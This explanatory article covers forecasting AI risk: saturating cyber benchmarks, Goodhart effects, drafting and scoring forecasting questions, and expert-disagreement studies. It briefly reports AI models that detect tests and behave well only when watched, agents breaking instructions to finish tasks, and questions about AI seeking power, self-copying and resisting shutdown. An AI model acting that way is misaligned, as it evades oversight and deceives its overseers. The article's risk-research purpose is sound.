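Scores by Anthropic's Claude models on Cybench, one of SaferAI's two proxies, rose from about 20% to 100% in little more than a year. GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of the benchmark in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 60% later that year. In 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved practically all of it, and Claude Mythos Preview then scored 100% on the first attempt. AI World reports that Anthropic has declared the test saturated. BountyBench, the other proxy, had more room, with a best score of 12.5% in SaferAI's 2025 paper.

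The replacements are saturating too. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by a security company, argues that one of the 24 benchmarks SaferAI screened is now saturated, and that a benchmark can saturate below 100% because some of the remaining failures don't cleanly reflect a system's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tracks the length of the hacking tasks AI systems can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, two later systems substantially exceeded the revised trend, and one of Anthropic's models has now cleared all of the institute's simulated attacks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's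 AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

People who rely on a proxy may not notice when it has worn out. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks progress towards dangerous AI capabilities, uses Cybench partly because of its active leaderboard. The site still showed a top score of 55% after six months without an update. It lists that score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scores 60% in SaferAI's paper, so a forecasting question with a threshold of 58% could resolve either way depending on the source.

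A question that depends on a benchmark should therefore have a near deadline. For a longer series, the modeller should start using a harder test before AI systems reach the top score on the old one, so that at least a few systems have scores on both.

### How proxies mislead

Once every leading system scores close to 100%, a high score is about equally likely whether or not a system is unusually dangerous, so its likelihood ratio falls towards 1. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The scores alone can't settle whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger or those benchmarks miss an important difference between the models.

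Another weakness of behavioural tests, which experts at Jackson's workshop also raised, is that some AI models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose that agents pass a laboratory test of obedience 95% of the time if M is false, and 90% of the time if M is true because they behave well when they detect a test. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.95 for M (0.90/0.95), so it should barely change the probability of M. Q1 avoids this problem by relying on ordinary use, but its resolution then depends on what developers choose to report.

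Selective reporting can be just as damaging. If regulators start to fine developers for every serious incident they disclose, the developers whose agents misbehave most will have the most to hide. The chance of a yes on Q1 might then fall from 60% to 20% if M is true, and from 15% to 10% if M is false. A no should now lower the probability of M only from 30% to 28%, but a modeller who hadn't noticed the change would wrongly lower it to 17%.

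Jackson and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell how much AI contributed to an incident. Public databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's role, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of the damage also vary widely between sources. A count of AI-enabled attacks could stay low for years simply because nobody records that AI was involved.

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being informative once people have a reason to aim for it. Developers like to advertise high scores, and they can tune their systems to a test that is public and fixed. SaferAI's credibility criterion may make this worse, because the tests with the most citations and the best-known leaderboards are also the ones most worth training for. Developers can also have a reason to prefer a low score, because under many of their safety policies a high score on a dangerous skill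 triggers costly precautions.

Test designers can block the cruder forms of cheating. Anthropic describes a newer benchmark, ExploitBench, whose harder levels replay each attack with the computer's memory arranged in several random ways, so that a memorised address won't work. A separate scan of the transcripts looks for other tricks. Anthropic ran the tests on its own models but gave the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results. A developer can still train on thousands of similar tasks, after which the score may be a weaker measure of skill at anything else.

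### Drafting the question

Experts who know what would worry them are not necessarily good at writing forecasting questions. McCaslin and colleagues had their own team draft the questions. For each expert's idea, the team compared several versions by how much of the idea each kept, what could produce a false yes or a false no, how easily someone could resolve it, and how much effort forecasters would need to answer it.

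*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) includes the full text of detailed instructions for drafting questions, which the company FutureSearch wrote for AI agents. Most of the advice works equally well for people.

The question writer first defines the event. "Will Putin and Zelensky meet?" needs a definition of "meet" that settles whether a video call counts. When an event is too hard to define, it may help to ask about a part of it instead. Whether one country fires more than ten missiles at another within 24 hours is easier to settle than whether the two are at war, because "missile" is easier to define than "war".

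The next step is to set the threshold. FutureSearch prefers one to which a good forecaster would assign a probability between 30% and 70%, and tells its agents not to favour round numbers. That range makes sense for a tournament, because a question that everyone gets right can't separate good forecasters from bad ones. A risk modeller may accept a less likely event if its occurrence would be much stronger evidence.

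A question needs a start date, so that earlier events don't count, and a deadline with a time zone. The source has to be available on the resolution date and contain the right figure, so a monthly government statistic is a better choice than a report that a consultancy might publish. Many annual figures appear months after the year ends, too late for a question that has to resolve on 31 December.

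Sources can still fail, so the question should name a fallback resolver. Finally, the writer looks for edge cases. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes another automated system, in which one AI agent only searches for plausible events, loopholes and missing sources that would prevent a question from resolving clearly. The system also estimates whether ten independent readers would agree on the outcome, which is a good test for human writers to try with their colleagues.

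The invented Q1 might then look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | In ordinary use, an AI agent takes an action that its instructions ruled out, and this costs someone at least $100,000 or exposes the personal data of at least 1,000 people |
| Threshold | At least three of the five named developers each report such an action by one of their agents |
| Period | The reports appear between 1 January and 30 June 2027 (UTC) |
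| Source | The developers' incident pages and public filings with regulators |
| Fallback resolver | If sources conflict or disappear, three named people from outside the five companies decide by majority vote |
| Edge cases | Tests and staged attacks don't count, nor do actions by an agent that an outsider has hijacked. If two of the developers merge, reports about their agents still count separately. A developer that publishes nothing has reported nothing |

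The question excludes hijacked agents because those incidents are evidence of poor security, whereas M is about agents that break instructions to finish a task. Counting silence as a no makes the question easy to resolve but less informative, since a no could mean either that agents behaved well or that developers didn't disclose incidents.

### Three real questions

The conditional trees study printed the experts' original ideas beside the final questions, so it is possible to see what the drafting changed.

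One expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of life, for example by putting them on a blacklist, and the response is inadequate. The team's version, CX30, resolves yes if at least one of these things happens in some country by 2030:

- AI systems keep at least 1% of the population from a non-trivial part of their money for a year or more, or keep domestic entities from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP for as long.
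- In a liberal democracy, AI systems stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months.
- AI systems restrict access to the internet, or to legal parts of it, for more than 10% of the population for at least three months.
- AI systems legally restrict the access of more than 5% of citizens to some type or area of housing or employment for at least a year.

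This is far more definite than the original idea, and the team supplied useful comparisons, such as the 81,000 people on the US No Fly List in 2016. But it no longer requires the government's response to be inadequate, so a government that apologised and fixed the problem after a year would count just as much as one that did nothing.

The thresholds may also catch events that the expert wouldn't have found alarming. As another comparison, the team notes that UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 over possible financial crime. If each account belonged to a different person, the freezes affected more than 1% of the population. If AI systems had made those decisions and the freezes had lasted a year, the question would have resolved yes because of ordinary fraud control. Readers could also argue about whether the internet condition would apply if social networks used AI to estimate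 users' ages and shut out children. CX30 doesn't name a source or resolver to settle such arguments, or define when an AI system is "responsible" for a restriction that a human official approved. "By 2030" could also mean either the beginning or the end of that year.

MD30 takes the opposite approach. The expert's idea was that someone develops AI of the kind Carlsmith describes in his first premise. No single benchmark tests for the skills, planning and understanding of power that this requires. The question resolves yes if, by 2030, Joe Carlsmith says he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. If he is unavailable, a panel chosen by people who were researchers at Open Philanthropy in 2022 will decide.

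This keeps almost all of the meaning, and one email could settle it. But forecasters now have to predict Carlsmith's answer as well as AI progress. Even if such a system existed, he might be only 85% confident of it, which counts as a no, or he might interpret his own definition more strictly as AI improves. Suppose he would say yes with a probability of 70% if the system existed and 3% if it didn't. A yes would then have a likelihood ratio of 23, which is very strong evidence. A no would have a ratio of 0.31 and would only lower a 50% prior to 24%, so it would be a large mistake to conclude from a no that the system doesn't exist.

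PV50 combines the two approaches. It has two conditions, and both must hold:

- Before 2050, an AI system causes at least 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage within a year, and later analyses can't put the incident down entirely to human error or malice.
- By 2050, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, or a similarly respected figure if a panel nominates one, believes that fully and reliably understanding the inner workings of the largest AI models will not be feasible by 2060.

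Deaths and dollars are easy to count, and the expert had already chosen both thresholds and suggested relying on people like Olah. The team mainly added dates, a substitute for Olah, and the clause about human error or malice. That clause is meant to exclude accidents not really caused by the AI system, but the question doesn't specify whose analyses count. Few accidents are entirely due to human error, so almost any disaster involving AI might qualify. The $1 billion threshold also isn't adjusted for inflation, and at 2.5% a year it would be worth only about half as much in 2050 as in 2023. The second condition has the same weakness as MD30, with the added difficulty that Olah might hold the view in 2035 but drop it by 2049.

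### Joining conditions with AND or OR

PV50 also requires two conditions at once, which makes a no hard to interpret. Suppose the accident has a 70% chance, Olah's pessimism has a 30% chance, and the two are independent. The question then has a 21% chance of resolving yes. In most of the remaining 79%, the accident happened but interpretability went well, so a forecaster would learn very little from a no about whether there had been an accident.

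Joining conditions with AND is useful when each has an innocent explanation on its own. The question about a million deaths also requires experts to find that nobody in control of the AI systems intended the deaths. Without that condition, a conventional war fought with AI weapons would count, so a yes would be poor evidence of loss of control.

Joining conditions with AND needs care in a negative question. CX70, another question from the study, resolves yes if by 2070 *no* AI system meets all four of these conditions: high scores on a set of difficult questions, high scores on programming problems, good results on tests of alignment (whether an AI system's goals match what people want), and the confidence of safety researchers. Each added condition makes a yes more likely. If the only safe and brilliant system narrowly missed the programming threshold, the question would resolve yes, and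 that result would wrongly count as evidence that no such system exists.

OR is useful when several unlikely events would each be about equally strong evidence for the same node. CX30 is a reasonable case, since forecasters can't know in advance whether AI will first cause trouble in banking or in elections. HB30, which is about countries letting AI into decisions to launch nuclear weapons, combines events that are not equally strong evidence. It resolves yes if an official of a nuclear power confirms that AI has such a role, or if an official blames an AI system for a nuclear incident. But it also resolves yes if AI is a main worry among nuclear experts and US government spending on AI reaches 0.1% of GDP. Both could easily happen without AI having any part in launch decisions.

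Adding an alternative way for a question to resolve yes can make the question much less informative. Suppose event A has a 10% chance if a node is true and a 1% chance if it is false, for a likelihood ratio of 10. Event B has a 40% chance either way, independently of A. "A or B" then has a 46% chance if the node is true and a 41% chance if it is false, for a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

Asking separate questions avoids these losses. The table uses Q1 and Q2 from the invented network, with Q2 given the same probabilities as Q1. It shows the probability of M after each result, starting from 30%.

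| Result | Two separate questions | "Q1 and Q2" | "Q1 or Q2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 87% | 87% | 56% |
| One happens | 45% | 22% | 56% |
| Neither happens | 9% | 22% | 9% |

If you ask separate questions, you can always work out the answer to the combined question afterwards, but a combined question may not give you the separate answers. The study's team split two of the experts' ideas into a pair of questions each. Splitting takes more work because every extra question needs its own criteria, forecasts and probabilities. A compromise is to write one question that requires, say, two out of three events, as the team did for a question about AI systems writing academic reviews and commercial apps.

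Several questions about one node help most when they can fail for different reasons. Three questions that rely on developers' own reports would all fail if developers stopped reporting. An incident count, a survey of the companies that use the agents, and a test by an independent laboratory would together provide better evidence about M, even if each were a slightly weaker proxy.

### Letting AI write and resolve the questions

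Writing good questions takes so much labour that people have begun to automate it. In FutureSearch's system, AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles. Other agents rated each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it, and the system kept only those with the top rating on all three. After it removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

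In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed. Bosse and colleagues then had an expert forecaster carefully resolve a random 100 of the 1,499 questions. The expert found that three were unanswerable and should have been annulled. The system made four errors on this sample, because it failed to annul two of these and gave plainly wrong answers to two other questions.

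The team estimates from this that 3.9% of the questions need annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%) and that the system resolves 4.9% wrongly (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%). These estimates are slightly above the observed 3% and 4% because the team started from a prior that treats every rate as equally likely. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8%. The comparison probably makes the AI system look better than it is, because its questions ran for less than three months and had little time to go wrong. Other experts rated 149 of the questions before resolution and thought 8.1% were too flawed to resolve successfully and another 16.8% were trivial or uninteresting.

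The system too rarely concludes that a question has no answer. It annulled five of the 1,499, whereas the expert's sample implies that it should have annulled about 58. It also has trouble establishing that something did not happen. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list under certain orders. The answer was in a searchable database that the Gemini agents couldn't use properly. They found no news of such additions and wrongly concluded that there had been none. This is a serious weakness for risk monitoring, where an early sign may well be an obscure entry in a technical database.

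Still, an error rate of about 5% is tolerable for many purposes, especially since a person takes 13 minutes on average to resolve one of these questions, even with AI assistance, and would need about 325 hours for all 1,499. A modeller with only twenty important questions should have a person resolve them, which would take four or five hours.

FutureSearch designed its questions to test forecasters, and most are about current affairs such as regulation, markets and diplomacy. Hillebrandt's system suits risk modelling better because it starts from research papers and other texts on subjects like cybersecurity and biological threats. Hillebrandt reports that the system cut more than 300 candidate questions to 16, although the counts given for individual projects add up to only 122. A full run costs $15 to $30. The system scores each question for importance, urgency and other qualities, but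 it doesn't estimate the probability of a yes if a particular node is true or the probability if it is false. The modeller still has to supply both, because even a well-worded question can't update the model without them.

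## Picking the questions worth tracking

A modeller can usually write far more questions than anyone has time to forecast. Each question needs two conditional probabilities and somebody to look up the answer, so it makes sense to drop those that would hardly change the estimate of the top outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute has proposed a score for comparing questions by this effect and tried it in two studies of AI risk.

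### Value of information

In decision analysis, the value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned something first. McCaslin and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast of the top outcome. With U for the top outcome and c for a yes answer, they define it as:

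value of information = P(c) × D(c) + P(not c) × D(not c).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new forecast from the old one, a standard statistical measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If an answer changes the forecast of U from p to q, the divergence is:

D = q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, D is the gain they should expect from switching their forecast from p to q, assuming q is the right probability. D is measured in bits, and a forecaster gains one bit by doubling the probability they gave to the true result. D is zero if the forecast stays the same and positive if it moves in either direction, so good news counts as well as bad.

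In the invented network, a yes on Q1 would raise the forecast of H, the $10 billion incident, from 3.17% to 4.79%, and a no would lower it to 2.52%.

| Answer to Q1 | Probability of this answer | Forecast of H | Divergence (bits) | Entropy of H (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | – | 3.17% | – | 0.203 |
| Yes | 28.5% | 4.79% | 0.0054 | 0.278 |
| No | 71.5% | 2.52% | 0.0011 | 0.170 |

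The value of Q1 is 0.285 × 0.0054 + 0.715 × 0.0011, or about 0.0023 bits. That number means little without something to compare it with, which is why the table also gives the entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about U:

entropy of U = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is one bit when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. It is also the highest value of information any question about U could have, reached only if the answer reveals U itself. McCaslin and colleagues divide a question's value of information by the entropy to get the *percent of maximum*, the share of a person's uncertainty about U that they expect the answer to remove. For Q1 this is 0.0023 / 0.203, or 1.1%. The percentage lets us compare people with very different starting probabilities, because someone who gives U a probability of 0.1% has little uncertainty to remove.

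A single divergence does not measure a fall in uncertainty, although a footnote in the same study equates the two. A yes on Q1 would raise the entropy of H from 0.203 to 0.278 bits, because it would move the probability of H from 3.17% to 4.79%, closer to an even chance. A no would lower the entropy to 0.170 bits. The average of the two results, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.0023 bits below the starting entropy. A warning sign of an unlikely harm will therefore often leave a forecaster less sure whether the harm will happen.

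Q1's score of 1.1% is small, but it is about a fifth of the most that any question about M could achieve in this network. Even knowing for certain whether AI agents often break instructions would remove only 5.2% of the uncertainty about H. In the earlier case where regulators fine developers who disclose incidents, the value of Q1 falls to 0.0002 bits, less than a tenth of the original figure.

The formula doesn't account for when a question resolves. Learning whether S, the serious incident, happens by the end of 2028 would remove 20% of the uncertainty about H, far more than the answer to Q1 would. But that answer comes up to 18 months later than Q1's, and a yes means serious harm has already occurred. Ranking questions by this score alone would favour those that resolve too late to be of much use, so it's better to compare questions with similar deadlines.

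### Why dramatic events tend to score low

An event that would raise the probability of H from 3.17% to 30% can still score below Q1 if it has only a 0.1% chance of happening. Such an event would need its own arrow to H, since evidence about M alone can't raise the probability that far. The divergence after a yes would be 0.65 bits, about 120 times that of a yes on Q1, but it adds only 0.00065 bits once multiplied by the 0.1% chance. A no is almost certain and would leave the forecast at 3.14%. The event scores 0.3% of the maximum, less than a third of Q1's score.

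Likely events, by contrast, are limited in how much they can raise the probability of U. P(U) must be at least P(c) × P(U | c), so if an event c has a 50% chance, its occurrence can at most double P(U).

It is useful to calculate how much of the total risk comes from scenarios where the event happens. In the example, this is 0.1% of 30%, or 0.03 percentage points out of 3.17. The same event could matter a great deal to somebody who thought the harm was very unlikely. One superforecaster in McCaslin's study put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, and the chance of CX30, the question about AI locking many people out of some part of life, at 0.5%. If CX30 happened, this person would raise the chance of extinction to 10%. Half of their total risk therefore came from scenarios where this very unlikely event happened, and the question scored 25% of the maximum.

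### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether experts could produce better questions if an interviewer asked directly for informative ones. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They found the experts through their funder and their own contacts. Thirteen of the experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

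The interviews were one-to-one and lasted about an hour. The interviewer first spent about ten minutes explaining what a conditional tree was, then asked for the interviewee's current probability of extinction. Next, the interviewer asked what could happen by 2030 that would raise this probability the most. The interviewee brainstormed for five or ten minutes, heard the list read back, and picked the best idea or combined several. After adding detail, they gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened. The interviewer repeated these steps for 2050 and 2070, building a path of increasingly serious warnings. People who expected rapid progress in AI found those dates too late, so the team began letting interviewees choose their own. If someone started with a very high probability, the interviewer could ask for reassuring events instead.

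Each event had to be at least 10% likely in the interviewee's own judgement, in some cases assuming that the earlier events on the path had happened. The floor was meant to exclude dramatic but improbable events, which score badly, but it only partly worked. The interviewers still noticed a tendency to propose dramatic events, and worried experts may consider an event 10% likely when a superforecaster would think it much less likely. The team thinks a higher floor might have been better, and sometimes loosened a question's conditions afterwards to make a yes more likely. It also regrets not asking interviewees for the probability of each event, which it needed to calculate scores from the interviews themselves. Anyone whose interview led to one of the highest-value questions received $1,000.

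The interviews produced 75 questions. Rating them all properly, at about 20 minutes each, would have taken each rater 25 hours. The team therefore asked eight superforecasters to spend about a minute on each question, and had five colleagues who knew the worried experts' views stand in for those experts. Eleven of the interview questions advanced to a longer survey, including two chosen at random from the lower half to check the filter. The superforecasters later rated two more, along with the most popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

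### How the questions scored

The interview questions that resolved by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular platform questions with similar deadlines (p = .025). The ratio was eleven for later questions, but there were so few of them that the difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. A separate group of 11 worried experts rated some of the same questions, with four to six answering each.

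| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response is weak | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of some part of life (CX30) | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
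| Experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will become feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on AI is high, but safety looks difficult and gets little political attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and safe (CX70) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment (platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | not asked |
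| AI matches human intelligence (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The scores are average percentages of the maximum. They show that deliberately searching for informative questions yields better ones than choosing by popularity, which McCaslin and colleagues admit is unsurprising. People on forecasting sites mostly answer questions that interest them for their own sake. Most of the interview questions had also passed a filter based on ratings from the same eight superforecasters, whereas the team chose the platform questions by number of users. A fairer comparison would be with an equally deliberate search that takes less work, such as asking experts to pick the best questions from an existing list.

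The comparison also depends on who does the rating. The experts rated only two platform questions, but they ranked one of them, on whether AI will match human intelligence by 2040, third of the 13 questions in their survey. A modeller who had relied on the superforecasters would have dropped it. The experts also scored questions resolving later much higher, averaging 5.9% for those resolving in 2050–2070 and 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. This suggests that questions that resolve early enough to give warning can be much less informative, although the superforecasters' averages for the two periods were almost the same.

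With only eight raters, one person can decide the ranking. CX30 averages 3.55% mainly because one superforecaster gave it 25%, while the other seven average about 0.5%. The top question, on a million deaths, also depends on one rater's strong opinion. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the team found no significant difference between any two questions' average scores. The question about shutting down a power-seeking system may be a better choice than either of these, because it did best among the later questions when the team repeatedly resampled the superforecasters' answers.

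The one-minute forecasts are another weak point. Every superforecaster gave the question on deep learning revenue a score of zero in that round, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. It reached the longer survey only because the experts' stand-ins liked it, and they weren't reliable either, since their rankings of the 2030 questions ran opposite to those of the actual experts. Some of the sixty or so questions that nobody rated again may well have been better than the ones that went through.

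A deeper problem is that all these scores rest on forecasters' predictions of how they would change their own minds, which are hard to make. Many forecasters at first broke the rules of probability by giving a higher chance to the event and extinction both happening than to extinction happening at all, and had to revise their answers. Nobody has yet compared the predicted changes with real ones, which the team suggests doing when the first questions resolve in 2030. Forecasts can also change for other reasons. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one superforecaster's forecast rose from 0.1% to 0.4% and another's from 1% to 4.2%. The team thinks this may be due to events in those months or to thinking harder about the scenarios.

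The method also takes a lot of work. Scoring 13 questions took 24 interviews, a team of question writers and several surveys, and the experts were much less keen to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews with one or two questions each, and possibly using AI models for some of the work. Someone who already has a Bayesian network can get a rough ranking without a survey, as with Q1, because the network's tables contain the probabilities used in the formula. That ranking depends on the accuracy of the tables, so it would still be worth asking a few forecasters about the top-ranked questions.

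### Choosing several questions together

The five highest-scoring questions may provide much the same information, so they are not necessarily the best set of five. Q2, the second effect of M from earlier, would also be worth 0.0023 bits on its own, but it adds only about 0.0015 bits on average once the answer to Q1 is known. A tenth question of the same kind would add very little, so a lower-scoring question about a different node could be a better choice.

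To find out how questions combine, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four leading ones: CX30, the feasibility of pathogens, the million deaths, and the shutdown of a power-seeking system. For each of the 16 resulting scenarios, they estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Before learning any answers, they gave extinction an average probability of 0.94%. That probability would be 10.7 times as high if all four answers were yes, and about 0.3 times as high if all four were no. Four noes would therefore remove most of the risk these forecasters saw, even though no single question had an average score above 7% of the maximum. Each extra question doubles the number of scenarios, so surveys like this can cover only a handful of questions.

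### Questions that would narrow a disagreement

A question can be informative to two people and still leave them as far apart as before. McCaslin and colleagues therefore use a second measure, the *value of discrimination*, which is how much a question should reduce the disagreement between two people:

value of discrimination = disagreement now − expected disagreement after the answer.

They measure disagreement with the same divergence as before, taken in both directions because nobody knows which person is right. To calculate the expected disagreement, they need a single probability of a yes, which they get by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The result is positive if the question should bring the pair closer together and negative if it should drive them apart. Dividing it by the current disagreement gives the share that the question should remove.

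For example, suppose two people accept every table in the invented network, but one gives M a 10% chance and the other gives it 60%. Their forecasts of H are then 2.2% and 4.6%. If Q1 resolves no, their forecasts would become 1.9% and 3.7%. If it resolves yes, they would become 3.2% and 5.9%, which is slightly further apart in percentage points but closer as a ratio. By this measure, Q1 should remove about 29% of their disagreement, even though it scores only 1.1% for information about H. If they agreed about M but disagreed about the chance of H after a serious incident, Q1 would remove little of their disagreement.

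### Two camps on AI catastrophe

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, used both measures in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven researchers concerned about AI risk. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population below 1 million or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year.

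The median sceptic began at 0.10% and ended at 0.12%, while the median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. The discussions only partly explain the concerned camp's small shift. Three of the six members who lowered their forecasts cited the response of policymakers and the public to recent AI progress. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. In a survey at the end, each camp could summarise the other's main arguments fairly well.

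The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions that might explain the disagreement. They turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked for about an hour's work on each of four questions with more careful wording. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

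A single question can account for most of a large disagreement about risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe two imaginary people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. Learning whether it happens would remove 99% of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute comments that when people disagree this much, probably no single question would help a lot, because they would already disagree less if one existed, but Rosenberg and colleagues' own example shows that this doesn't follow.

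The real camps were different because they disagreed about what the evidence would mean. The median concerned participant gave the METR question a 25% chance of a yes, and the median sceptic 1%. But after a yes, the median forecasts of catastrophe would still be 25% and 1%. Both camps thought that AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about when it would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, so events before 2030 can't settle much of that disagreement.

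The two camps also wanted to know different things. The table gives each camp's median percent of maximum for some of the questions, all of which resolve by about 2030.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0.00% |
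| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.00% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 0.00% | 2.04% |
| A panel finds that a theoretical solution to alignment exists | 0.01% | 1.51% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The concerned camp mostly cared about whether researchers could make AI systems safe. The sceptics would not worry much more until they saw lethal technologies, or real AI systems seeking power. The METR question is therefore unusually useful for a shared model, since it matters to both camps and concerns something testable.

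Each camp's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is a reasonable choice, since those people would presumably have seen strong new evidence. But a modeller wants to know what that evidence might be and which node it concerns, so such a question works better as a check on the whole model than as a proxy for any part of it.

Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp. Besides economic growth, they included whether the US government would require testing of AI systems before release, and whether AI would write academic articles and popular apps by itself. People often discuss such events as signs of where AI is heading. Some of the zeros may be due to poor wording, though. Two of the six were about whether AI systems tend to seek power and resist shutdown, a subject that both camps considered important and that the METR question covered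 better.

Rosenberg and colleagues also list "red flags", events that would greatly increase someone's concern, however unlikely they are. One is a pair of incidents by 2030 in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people. The median sceptic gave this a chance of about 0.25% and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if it happened, but the question's median score was only 0.01% of the maximum. Updating forecasts of such an event every month would waste effort, but it would still be sensible to decide in advance how to respond, since that takes little work.

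This red flag also shows how unstable conditional forecasts can be. The median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe if the incidents happened at 37% in a ten-minute version of the question and 17% in an hour-long version. The camp's starting point was 25%. The organisers had worded the second version more carefully, which may explain part of the change. But both answers make sense, since deadly incidents would suggest that AI is dangerous and might also frighten governments into acting. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional trees study raised the same issue about CX30, which made the experts in that study *more* worried. The value of information is positive whichever way a forecast moves, so a question can score well even when raters disagree about whether a yes would be good or bad news.

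## Estimating how much a proxy says about a node

Modellers can calculate the value of a question only after filling in the network's tables with numbers. In AI risk, they mostly get these numbers by *elicitation*, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people or AI models.

### Two ways to ask about a link

In the invented network, M is the claim that AI agents often break instructions, and Q1 is the question of whether at least three of five developers will report serious incidents. A modeller can estimate how likely the reports are if M is true and if it is false, which is the form the network's tables use. They can also estimate how likely M is if the reports appear and if they don't.

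Asking about the reports suits people who know how the proxy arises. Someone who has handled incidents at an AI developer can judge whether a company would notice misbehaviour and disclose it, even without knowing how common misbehaviour is. Their answer also remains usable if the prior for M changes.

Asking about the node suits people who know the node's subject, such as security specialists who have studied many attacks. It is also the only practical form when the node is a quantity, such as the number of criminal groups. If experts were asked about a hacking test instead, they would have to estimate the chance of each test score for every possible number of groups. Forecasts of biological risk often ask about the node too. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or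 1.5% if AI had several hypothetical capabilities.

The drawback is that the answer includes the expert's own prior. Suppose an expert gives M a 50% chance now and 80% after a yes on Q1. The network's prior for M is 30%, so copying the 80% into the network would overstate the evidence. The expert's odds rose from 1 to 4, a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the network's 30% to 63%. A modeller who asks for the probability of the node should therefore also ask for the expert's prior.

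### Checking the answers against the prior

By the weighted-average rule from earlier, an expert's prior must equal the average of their two updated probabilities, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Suppose an expert gives M a 30% chance, which would rise to 60% after a yes and fall to 25% after a no, and thinks a yes is 30% likely. The weighted average is 35.5% rather than 30%, so at least one of the four numbers is wrong. The expert may have underrated how reassuring a no would be, and lowering the 25% to about 17% would make the numbers consistent. Or they may have overrated the chance of a yes, and lowering that to about 14% would also work. The modeller can't tell from the numbers alone which is wrong, so they should show the expert the contradiction and let them decide what to change.

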